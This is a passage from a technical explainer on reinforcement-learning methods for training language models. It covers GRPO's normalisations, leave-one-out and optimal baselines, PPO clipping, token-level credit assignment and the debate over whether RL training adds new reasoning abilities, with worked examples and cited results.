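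Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1 in every group with mixed rewards, so a group split 7 to 1 has the same average as one split 4 to 4. Without the division, the averages would be 0.11 and 0.25. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it says that almost-decided prompts, such as a group split 7 to 1, end up with larger advantages than evenly split ones.

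The division changes what training maximises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, apart from clipping, GRPO with large groups is equivalent to RLOO maximising 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. By this measure, raising the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. Some developers may want that emphasis on hard prompts, but it is a choice of objective, not a way to reduce noise.

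Dividing by the standard deviation has a worse effect when rewards are graded. Rewards of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.700 give the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If a model scores how human a reply seems, a difference of 0.001 is probably noise, yet GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a clear success. Under leave-one-out, the largest advantage would be 0.001. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) notes that REINFORCE++, a related method, normalises across the whole batch instead. All prompts in a step then share one scale, so tiny differences within a group stay tiny.

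When all rewards in a group are equal, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is zero here, so programs add a tiny number to the denominator to get 0 instead of 0/0. The model learns nothing from such a group, even if every text in it is excellent or terrible. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain only failures. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out groups with equal rewards and samples more prompts to fill the batch.

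*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a side effect of learning only from mixed groups. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, groups of eight with mixed rewards have an average success rate of about 18 per cent, so their baseline is too high. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. The bias distorts what one can infer from a single group, but the leave-one-out gradient is still right on average over all groups, including those that contribute zero.

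### Dividing by the length

The original GRPO objective also divides each text's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, training pushes down each token of a 1,000-token answer only a tenth as hard as each token of a 100-token one. Among correct answers, the shorter ones get a stronger push per token. Liu and colleagues conclude that this teaches the model to write short correct answers and long wrong ones. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length.

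Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, drops both divisions, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Some of the lengthening that researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore have come from GRPO's formula.

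The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged also no longer holds when texts are weighted by length. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) shows that with a weight w on each text, the average update for a prompt is ∇E[wR] − b · ∇E[w]. If w is 1/length and b is positive, the baseline term lowers the average of 1/length, which favours longer texts whatever their reward. A model meant to write like people would therefore drift away from the typical range of lengths of people's messages.

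### An approximation to the optimal baseline

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, make the optimal baseline practical with an assumption. If the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, the squared gradient of a text is proportional to its length. The baseline for a group is then a length-weighted mean, which costs nothing extra to compute:

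b = Σ lᵢRᵢ / Σ lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the length of text i. They call the method OPO. Suppose the correct answer in the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 has 600 tokens and each wrong answer has 200. The baseline is 600/1,200 = 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5.

The assumption fails in the two-token example, where the tokens share one parameter and the slopes of "a" and "b" cancel in the mixed texts, so the gradients are far from orthogonal. All the texts have the same length, so the formula gives 0.25 instead of the optimal 0.5. The formula also includes each text's own reward, which here scales the text's advantage by a factor that depends on its length. Compared with a weighted mean of only the other texts, the formula halves the advantage of the 600-token answer but reduces that of each 200-token answer by only a sixth. This is a small bias against learning from long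 texts.

Hao and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with OPO and with GRPO. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, a single answer was correct 68.5 per cent of the time with OPO and 68.0 per cent with GRPO. On AIME 2025, the figures were 50.0 and 50.2 per cent. The gap was larger when each model had 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The OPO model solved 85.3 per cent of the problems at least once, and the GRPO model solved 81.3 per cent. This gap is hard to attribute to the baseline, because OPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

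*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) applies the same minimisation to a separate baseline for each position in a long text.

### Reusing old samples

Generating texts takes time, so many programs make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the texts no longer come from the current model. The program can correct for this by multiplying each text's contribution by the importance ratio

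ρ(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y).

The weighted estimate is unbiased over samples from the old model, but its variance grows quickly with the length of the text. Suppose every token is "a" or "b", and the old model writes "a" with probability 0.5 while the current model writes it with probability 0.6. Each "a" multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each "b" multiplies it by 0.8. For a text of T tokens, the variance of the ratio is 1.04ᵀ − 1, which is 0.08 for 2 tokens, about 50 for 100 tokens and over 300 million for 500. When the variance is this large, a few texts with huge ratios dominate the batch.

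PPO reduces this variance in two ways, both of which introduce bias. It uses a separate ratio for each token instead of the product, ignoring how the probability of the earlier tokens has changed. In the example, the variance of one token's ratio is only 0.04. PPO also clips. For a token with ratio ρ and advantage A, it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" moves a value outside the range to its nearest end and ε is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token contributes no further gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2. If it is negative, this happens below 0.8. A token that started with a probability of 0.1 can thus rise only to about 0.12 before its gradient stops, while one that started at 0.9 never reaches the limit. Clipping keeps a stale batch from moving the model too far, but the average update is no longer the true gradient.

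With one update per fresh batch, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Hao and colleagues compared one update per batch with two, using GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One update gave higher single-attempt accuracy, with 55.4 per cent against 53.5 on AIME 2024 and 38.4 per cent against 36.2 on AIME 2025. With 16 attempts on AIME 2025, two updates scored higher, with 66.7 per cent against 62.7. The two-update version also used clipping and a small entropy bonus, so the two versions differed in more than the age of the samples.

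When a system generates and trains at the same time, a batch can contain texts from several versions of the model, each with its own mean reward. *DORA* compares using a separate baseline for each version with using one baseline pooled across versions, which ignores the differences between their mean rewards.

### REINFORCE against PPO

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues challenged the long-held view that REINFORCE is too noisy for large language models and that PPO is a better choice. They trained Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. Within each setting, all methods used the same reward model, trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts with reference texts from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

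| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE with the simplest baseline beat PPO in all three settings, and RLOO beat both. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to gradients being less noisy than theory suggests, because a well-trained starting model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Two further findings support this explanation. PPO's reward rose steadily as they relied less on the critic to reduce variance. Clipping affected the loss less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results.

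The finding that PPO did worse is more convincing than the size of the gap. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that this PPO run went wrong. No human raters checked GPT-4's judgments either.

Developers have since moved away from critics, as Ahmadian and colleagues recommended. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that policy-gradient methods without a critic dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. Newer comparisons are therefore mostly between critic-free estimators, and the differences are smaller. Dr. GRPO saved tokens more than it raised accuracy, and OPO's single-attempt results were within about half a point of GRPO's. Huang and colleagues report that their gradient-weighted baseline improved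 accuracy over standard baselines on Qwen3-4B-Base, and that an adaptive learning rate improved RLOO, GRPO and the greedy baseline.

The trained models also resemble one another. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO, PPO and RLOO all changed the model's choices at only a small fraction of token positions.

These newer experiments used mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong. They provide little evidence about graded scores for human-like text, where small differences in reward may be noise. Leave-one-out is the safer default for such scores because it removes a common offset without magnifying these small differences or changing the weight of each prompt.

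## Credit assignment: one reward, many tokens

Suppose the model of the manager's staff replies, "Sure, what time shall I commence?" A reader gives the reply a low score because nobody on the staff would write "commence". REINFORCE gives every token in the reply the same negative advantage, so the update makes "Sure" less likely along with "commence". Credit assignment is the task of finding which tokens raised or lowered the reward.

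The updates still average to the true gradient, because "Sure" also appears in replies that score well, but each update is noisy. Credit assignment reduces this noise by giving each token its own weight.

### Reward-to-go

The simplest improvement is to weight each token by its return, also called its reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that token onward. A token can't affect earlier rewards, so including them only adds noise. Suppose each "a" in the two-token example earned 0.5 as soon as the model wrote it. The true gradient is again 0.25. Weighting both tokens by the total reward gives a variance of 0.1875, while weighting each by its reward-to-go gives about 0.094.

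This doesn't help with most scores for finished texts, because with a single reward at the end every token's return is R.

### The value of a prefix

A prefix is the text up to some point. Its value V is the average reward of the texts the model would write if it continued from there. With a single reward at the end, the advantage of a token is the change in value it causes:

A(token) = V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix before the token).

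For a finished text, the value is simply its reward. In the original two-token example, where only "aa" earns 1, the value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after "a" and 0 after "b". Multiplying each token's advantage by its log-probability slope of 0.5 or −0.5 and adding the results gives these estimates:

| Text | Reward | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
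| aa | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0.375 |
| ab | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| ba | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| bb | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

The average is still 0.25, but the variance falls from 0.1875 to about 0.016. The best single baseline reduced it only to 0.0625. The text "ab" shows where the improvement comes from. Plain REINFORCE makes no update on it because its reward is 0. With prefix values, the update makes "a" more likely as a first token and "b" less likely as a second one.

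The estimate stays unbiased for two reasons. Given the text up to and including a token, the average of R is the value of that prefix, so replacing R with this value doesn't change the average update. The value before the token doesn't depend on the token, so subtracting it as a baseline doesn't change the average update either.

In practice, nobody knows the values of prefixes, so a training program has to estimate them.

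### Scoring unfinished texts

Some scores can also be computed for unfinished text. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained translation models on a smoothed version of BLEU and computed it for every prefix. Each token's reward was the change in score it caused. If the score after each of three tokens is 10, 25 and 20, the rewards are 10, 15 and −5. They add up to the final score, so this reward shaping leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The tokens' rewards-to-go are 20, 10 and −5. Each equals the final score minus the score of the previous prefix, so shaping amounts to using that prefix's score as a baseline.

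The method needs no extra generation, only a score for each prefix. Bahdanau and colleagues report that shaping slightly improved REINFORCE at correcting misspelt text and brought moderate gains in translation.

The score of a prefix can differ greatly from its value, because the score measures only the text so far and not how it is likely to end. In the two-token example, "a" and "b" both score 0 as unfinished texts, so shaping changes nothing. Many scores also make little sense for half a reply. For example, a reader can hardly judge how human "Sure, what" is.

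### Sampling completions

A program can estimate the value of any prefix by letting the model finish it several times and averaging the scores. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) does this for every token of a sampled text. For each token, it keeps the text through that token, samples N completions from the generator and uses their average score as the token's weight. The last token gets the text's own score. The reward in the paper came from a classifier, but the method works with any score for a finished text. Subtracting the average score for the previous prefix turns the weight into an advantage.

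For a text of 100 tokens with 10 completions per position, the model has to write 49,500 extra tokens. Yu and colleagues suggest using a simpler, faster model for the completions when speed matters. *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (2018) confirms that completions stabilise this kind of training but require a great deal of computation.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation by estimating values only between the steps of a solution to a mathematics problem. It splits solutions at line breaks or punctuation, samples nine completions from each boundary and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage. It uses the completions only to estimate values, not to train the model. The rest of the algorithm is PPO.

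The VinePPO paper trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. Accuracy improved as the number of completions rose from one to three to nine.

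Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration on the small model and up to twice as long on the large one, but VinePPO saved time overall because it needed fewer iterations. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time on the small model, and in about 36 per cent of the steps and two thirds of the time on the large one. The saving over RLOO and GRPO may be smaller, because they have neither a critic to train nor extra completions to generate.

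### Learned critics

A critic avoids the extra generation by learning to predict values. Bahdanau and colleagues trained one that reads the text so far and predicts, for every token in the vocabulary, the score Q to expect if that token comes next. The update at each position is then a sum over all possible tokens:

Σ ∇p(token | prefix) · Q(token | prefix).

This removes the noise from sampling one token at that position, but any error in the critic's predictions biases the update.

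Bahdanau and colleagues trained the critic by temporal-difference learning. The target for a token is its immediate reward plus the critic's average prediction one position later. These targets are less noisy than the final score but can make training unstable, because the critic learns from its own predictions. They therefore computed the targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, and training failed completely when the copy was updated as fast as the original. They also had to penalise differences between the predictions for different tokens, because the critic's predictions were sometimes far too high for tokens that the model rarely wrote.

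The critic also took the reference translation as input, which is legitimate because the critic is used only during training. The same method would work for a reward that compares a model's reply with a real person's.

The table gives BLEU for German-to-English translation, with about 153,000 sentence pairs for training.

| Training method | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.33 | 21.46 |
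| REINFORCE, simple learned baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 |
| Critic's values in the update | 21.66 | 22.45 |

Here the critic helped most when used only as a baseline, where its errors can't bias the update. On English-to-French, with more than 12 million sentence pairs and some maximum-likelihood training mixed in, using the critic's values in the update worked better. With greedy decoding, this scored 30.85, compared with 29.83 for the critic as a baseline and 29.33 for maximum likelihood alone. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients helped on the small dataset by preventing overfitting.

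PPO's critic predicts one value per prefix. To test these predictions for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed near-exact values from 256 completions per step. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of these values started low and rose to 65 per cent during training. Estimates from nine completions were that close 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Such estimates can only be multiples of 1/9, none of which is within 0.05 of 0.5, so most prefixes must have been close to certain success or certain failure. This makes the critic's errors look worse.

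In a second test, the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix. It did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorisation, while later steps vary more.

A standard check would not have revealed any of this. The critic explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in rewards, which usually indicates good training. But a critic can probably reach that figure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The critic and its optimiser also take up 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

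PPO also has a setting, λ, for how much it relies on the critic. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the difference between two predicted values, as in the table for the two-token example. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the predicted value before the token. The λ = 1 formula is unbiased even with a bad critic, but it does much less to assign credit to individual tokens. In the text "ab", the first token gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the update lowers the probability of "a" even though it was the right start. With perfect value predictions, the variance is about 0.047, three times that of the difference formula.

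Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best for PPO, as Ahmadian and colleagues had. VinePPO uses the difference formula, so its gains over PPO may come partly from the formula and not only from more accurate values. However, the formula is safe to use only when the values are accurate.

### Step-level reward models

A step-level reward model, or process reward model, scores each step of a solution separately. Human annotators can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions. Programs can also label them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes the method of Math-Shepherd, which labels a step as correct if enough completions from it reach the right answer. A reward model trained on these labels is essentially a critic trained in advance on sampled completions, and it can score a new text without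 further generation. Automatic labels are cheaper but often worse than human ones, according to research cited by Yang and colleagues.

If a program adds up the step scores as rewards, the model can get a higher total reward by writing more steps. Three steps that score 0.9 each total 2.7, while ten total 9. Using the differences between successive prefix scores as rewards avoids this problem, because the differences add up to a fixed total. Zhang describes another remedy, PURE, which values a position by the lowest score among its future steps instead of their sum, so extra safe steps can't make up for a mistake.

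Another method, SPRO, judges a step without a separate reward model by measuring how much the chance of a correct answer drops when the step is missing. Zhang reports that it trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. All these methods use problems with a correct answer. It isn't clear what a correct step would be in a casual message, so there is no obvious source of labels for human-like text.

### Weights from the model's own activity

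Estimating values requires completions, a critic or labels. An alternative that needs none of these is to keep a single advantage for the text and spread it unevenly over the tokens, using signals the model already provides. One such signal is surprisal, −log p(token), which gives more weight to tokens that the model gave a low probability. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that such signals work badly with LoRA, a common training method that keeps the original model fixed and trains only a small added component, the adapter. The fixed model largely determines the probabilities, so they are a poor guide to where training has changed the model.

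ARCA measures the adapter's effect directly. The program runs the text through the model with the adapter on and off and computes, at each token, the distance between the model's two final internal states. It then scales these distances so that they add up to 1 and uses them as weights. This requires one extra pass over the text and no generation.

Lafuente-Mercado trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH for 100 steps and tested it on 200 problems. With greedy decoding, equal weights gave 62.0 per cent correct answers, ARCA 59.0 and surprisal 52.0. With four attempts per problem, equal weights gave 67.5 per cent and ARCA 68.0. Differences of a few points may be chance, given one training run per method and 200 problems, so the experiment shows no gain in accuracy from ARCA. By a standard measure of concentration, surprisal concentrated the weight on about 5 per cent of the tokens, compared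 with 33 per cent for ARCA.

Weights of this kind are also never negative, so every token in a failed text is still penalized, only to different degrees. Prefix values don't have this limitation. In "ab", no such weighting could reward the first token and penalize the second. The weights also depend on the sampled text, so the weighted update is not, in general, an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

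### Why one weight often suffices for short replies

Ahmadian and colleagues found no benefit from modelling partial texts when training on human preferences. Later findings help explain why. Kazemnejad and colleagues observed that most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so there is little credit to distribute. Zhang similarly argues that one weight per text works reasonably well for single responses because they contain only a few critical decisions.

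For short texts, sampling more of them may also be more efficient than sampling completions. For a chat reply of 20 tokens, five completions from each position would take 950 extra tokens, enough for 47 more whole replies. Averaging the gradient over 48 replies to different prompts divides its variance by 48. Ignoring the compute needed to train on the additional replies, completions are worthwhile only if they reduce the variance of a single reply's gradient by a factor of more than 48. In the two-token example, even perfect values reduce it only by a factor of 12.

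The argument weakens as texts get longer, because longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens that add noise, and each additional text takes more compute to generate. VinePPO's larger lead on competition problems fits this pattern, though those problems are also harder.

### Conversations and tasks with many turns

In a conversation, the model writes several turns and receives a response after each. Zhang describes credit assignment in this setting as working out which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. Tasks in which a model uses tools or browses the web typically take 10 to more than 100 turns and often produce over 100,000 tokens. If a wrong action in the third turn ruins the task, giving every token the same weight penalises dozens of sensible later turns just as much. Zhang cites experiments in which PPO with one reward per episode failed to learn good behaviour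 over many turns, while a method that assigned credit to individual turns succeeded.

Sampling completions also becomes harder. A program can continue a solution from the middle by feeding the text so far back into the model, but to continue a conversation, it also needs the other party to respond again from the same state. Another model can simulate the other party as often as necessary, but a real customer can't forget everything after the third turn and resume from there. If the model uses tools, the program also has to restore the files or web pages as they were.

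Learning from recorded conversations has a deeper problem, because the record may lack something that affected both the action and the outcome. Zhang proves that it may then be impossible to tell from the record whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose a salesperson offers a discount only to customers who sound hesitant, the transcripts don't show the hesitation, and every customer buys. The same transcripts could arise in two ways. The hesitant customers might have left without the discount, or they might have bought anyway, and a discount would have made the other customers suspicious.

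Some newer methods therefore look for credit in hindsight, without replaying anything. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, let a run finish and then compute the likelihood of each action twice: once with the original prompt, and once with a prompt that gives the final result of the run as the goal. An action that becomes more likely when the model knows the result gets more weight. In simplified form, the target for action t in a run of T actions is

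weight(t) · γ^(T − t) · R,

where γ is the discount factor and the weight is the ratio of the two likelihoods, divided by its average over the run and limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The program compares this target with those of other actions taken in nearly identical situations, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole run.

RELACE was tested on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that can take up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where tasks can take up to 15. GiGPO, one of the other methods tested, compares actions from matching situations as RELACE does, but without using hindsight. The table gives success rates in per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

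| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 79.4 |

Computing the additional likelihoods took about 8 per cent of the training time, and the method needs no extra generation. GRPO's results show that a model can still learn a good deal over many turns with one weight per run, but credit for single actions clearly helped in ALFWorld.

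It is less clear how much of RELACE's lead over GiGPO comes from hindsight. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from another paper and used a discount factor of 0.6, where GiGPO used 0.95. At 0.6, finishing one step sooner multiplies an action's target by about 1.67. The hindsight weights can change the target by a factor of 1.5 at most, so the discount's bias toward short runs may matter more than hindsight.

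The hindsight weights also have no effect on runs with a reward of 0, because they multiply the reward. If a run fails after nine good actions and one bad one, every target is 0, and the likelihoods can't separate the bad action from the good ones.

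## The starting model and the limits of exploration

### Why training from scratch fails

REINFORCE learns from differences in reward between the texts a model writes, and a model with random parameters almost never produces any. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the reward is BLEU, and the model's text and the reference are each 20 words long. Without smoothing, BLEU is zero unless the two share at least one run of four words. Each text contains 17 such runs, which makes 289 possible matches, each with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁶. About one text in 35 trillion therefore gets a reward above zero. At 1,000 texts per second, the first one would take about 1,100 years to appear, and every update until then would be zero.

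Knowing the exact gradient wouldn't help much either. Suppose only one token is right, it earns a reward of 1, and the model gives it probability p. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the token's logit (its score before the softmax) is p(1 − p). Maximum likelihood follows the slope of log p, which is 1 − p. At p = 1/10,000, the maximum-likelihood update is 10,000 times as large.

Ranzato and colleagues tried plain REINFORCE on summarisation, translation and image captioning, and never got it to converge within a reasonable time.

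### Warm starts, MIXER and mixed losses

The usual remedy is a warm start, in which developers first train the model on human text by maximum likelihood and only then use REINFORCE. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, indicates how much this helps. According to Ranzato and colleagues, it is close to 10,000 for a random model and 50 for a good model trained on one of their datasets. The chance of writing the next four words as a person did therefore rises by a factor of about 200⁴, or 1.6 billion. Schmidt notes that tasks such as translation often need several passes of maximum-likelihood training before the source sentence guides the model to texts that earn a significant reward.

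Ranzato and colleagues went further with a schedule called MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). After the warm start, the program gives the model all but the last two or three words of a human sentence, and the model writes the ending. REINFORCE trains the model on the score of the complete sentence, while maximum likelihood continues to train it on the human part. After some passes through the data, the model's part grows by another two or three words, and this repeats until the model writes the whole sentence. The search stays manageable because the model starts with short endings. At a perplexity of 50, there are about 125,000 plausible three-word endings, but about 10³⁴ plausible 20-word sentences.

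The table gives results with greedy decoding. ROUGE-2, the score for summaries, is the share of the reference's word pairs that also appear in the summary.

| Task | Score | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Later work often uses a simpler recipe. Shirai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Text Generation with Artificial Negative Examples*, start from a maximum-likelihood model and then minimise a mixed loss,

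λ · (maximum-likelihood loss) + (1 − λ) · (REINFORCE loss),

because the REINFORCE loss alone makes training unstable. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, compared likelihood weights from 0 to 0.9 and got the best results at 0.3. For Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU was 24.29 after maximum likelihood, 24.72 after further training with REINFORCE alone and 25.04 with the mixed loss. The mixed loss gained about half a point over maximum likelihood on each of two other language pairs.

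They also found that a learned baseline made no difference. They attributed this to a trained translation model putting most of its probability on a few sentences, so that a single sample represents the average well. Ahmadian and colleagues later gave a similar reason for the low noise they saw in large language models. But a model that concentrates its probability also tries few alternatives, which led to a dispute about what REINFORCE was doing in translation.

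### Does the reward matter?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that much of the gain from REINFORCE might not come from the reward. They trained a German-to-English model by maximum likelihood, then by REINFORCE with a reward based on BLEU, which raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the REINFORCE training with a reward of 1 for every sample, the score rose to 30.72.

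With a constant reward, the average update is zero, yet training still changed the model. Choshen and colleagues point to the "peakiness effect", in which the most likely tokens become even more likely. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9. On average, nine draws in ten select it and raise its logit by 0.1 times the learning rate, while the other one lowers it by 0.9 times the learning rate. These changes average to zero, but training visits most contexts only a few times, so in most of them the top token's logit only rises. The sharper distribution can raise BLEU, as a lower temperature can.

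They also simulated how far REINFORCE can raise the probability of a good token that starts out unlikely. The simulation used a single softmax over 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earned 1, and the rest earned 0. The best token became the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real model, the correct token ranked fourth or lower in about half the contexts where it was not already first.

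Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with a wider set of experiments. They varied the sampling temperature, the baseline, the scaling of rewards and the number of samples per sentence. They also compared two starting models, one already trained on the translated talks used in the REINFORCE stage and the other trained on a different collection of texts. The table gives BLEU scores on talks for beam search with five candidates.

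| Training | Model trained on talks | Model trained on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward and running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on talks | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training is a relative of REINFORCE that compares several samples for the same sentence. Choshen and colleagues proved that its usual version can converge to parameters that don't maximise the expected reward, but this version did best among the reward-based methods here.

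The second column shows that the reward matters when the model has something to learn. The constant reward raised the average probability of the top token by 115 per cent, more than any other method, without improving the translations. This supports Kiegeland and Kreutzer's conclusion that gains in BLEU are not tied to sharpening. The runs with a real reward on unfamiliar texts support it less clearly, because scores were generally higher in those that sharpened the distribution more.

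MIXER's results also support the reply. When Ranzato and colleagues trained a summariser on ROUGE-2, its BLEU was 5.80, lower than the maximum-likelihood model's 8.16. Training on BLEU instead gave a BLEU of 9.32. General sharpening would not explain why the result depended so much on the choice of reward.

The first column is closer to what Choshen and colleagues saw, because their model had also learned from the same data before REINFORCE. All the gains there are small, at most about half a point. The gain from the constant reward still differs between the two papers, at 0.41 points in one and 0.01 in the other. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise notes that reinforcement learning struggles to improve on stronger starting models.

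Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all these methods would fail from a random start, but they found that sampling at a higher temperature moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. On unfamiliar texts, however, higher temperatures lowered BLEU, from 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8 to 22.62 at 1 and 21.58 at 1.2, probably because a model that is weak on the material generates too many bad sentences at high temperatures.

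### New abilities or better odds

The question has come up again, on a larger scale, with reasoning models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether training with a reward for correct answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it find known solutions more often. They use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

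Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent, because the original model would almost certainly have solved B at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The starting models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six training algorithms gave similar results, but fine-tuning on a stronger model's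 solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

A model can guess the right number after faulty reasoning, and a lucky guess is more likely over 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck doesn't explain the result on these problems, although the sample is small.

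Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept much of the diagnosis but show a way past the limit. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer fails, yet these are the problems it most needs to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues first sample 256 answers per problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 of these, ten that the original model rarely solves and ten just beyond its ability. They train the original model on these solutions with supervised fine-tuning, then with ordinary GRPO, and run this cycle three times.

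They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Compared with the starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 also rose. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues, because the new solutions came from a teacher. The results suggest that a few examples can be enough to get REINFORCE started on problems where it would otherwise learn nothing.

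Other researchers disagree more directly. Cai and colleagues cite studies that found real improvements when the evaluation considered the reasoning as well as the final answer. They also cite one in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or interaction over many turns might do better. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability. Raising a solution's probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 makes a great difference to someone who asks once, but it barely changes the chance of finding the solution in 1,000 attempts (k = 1,000).

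### How variety falls during training

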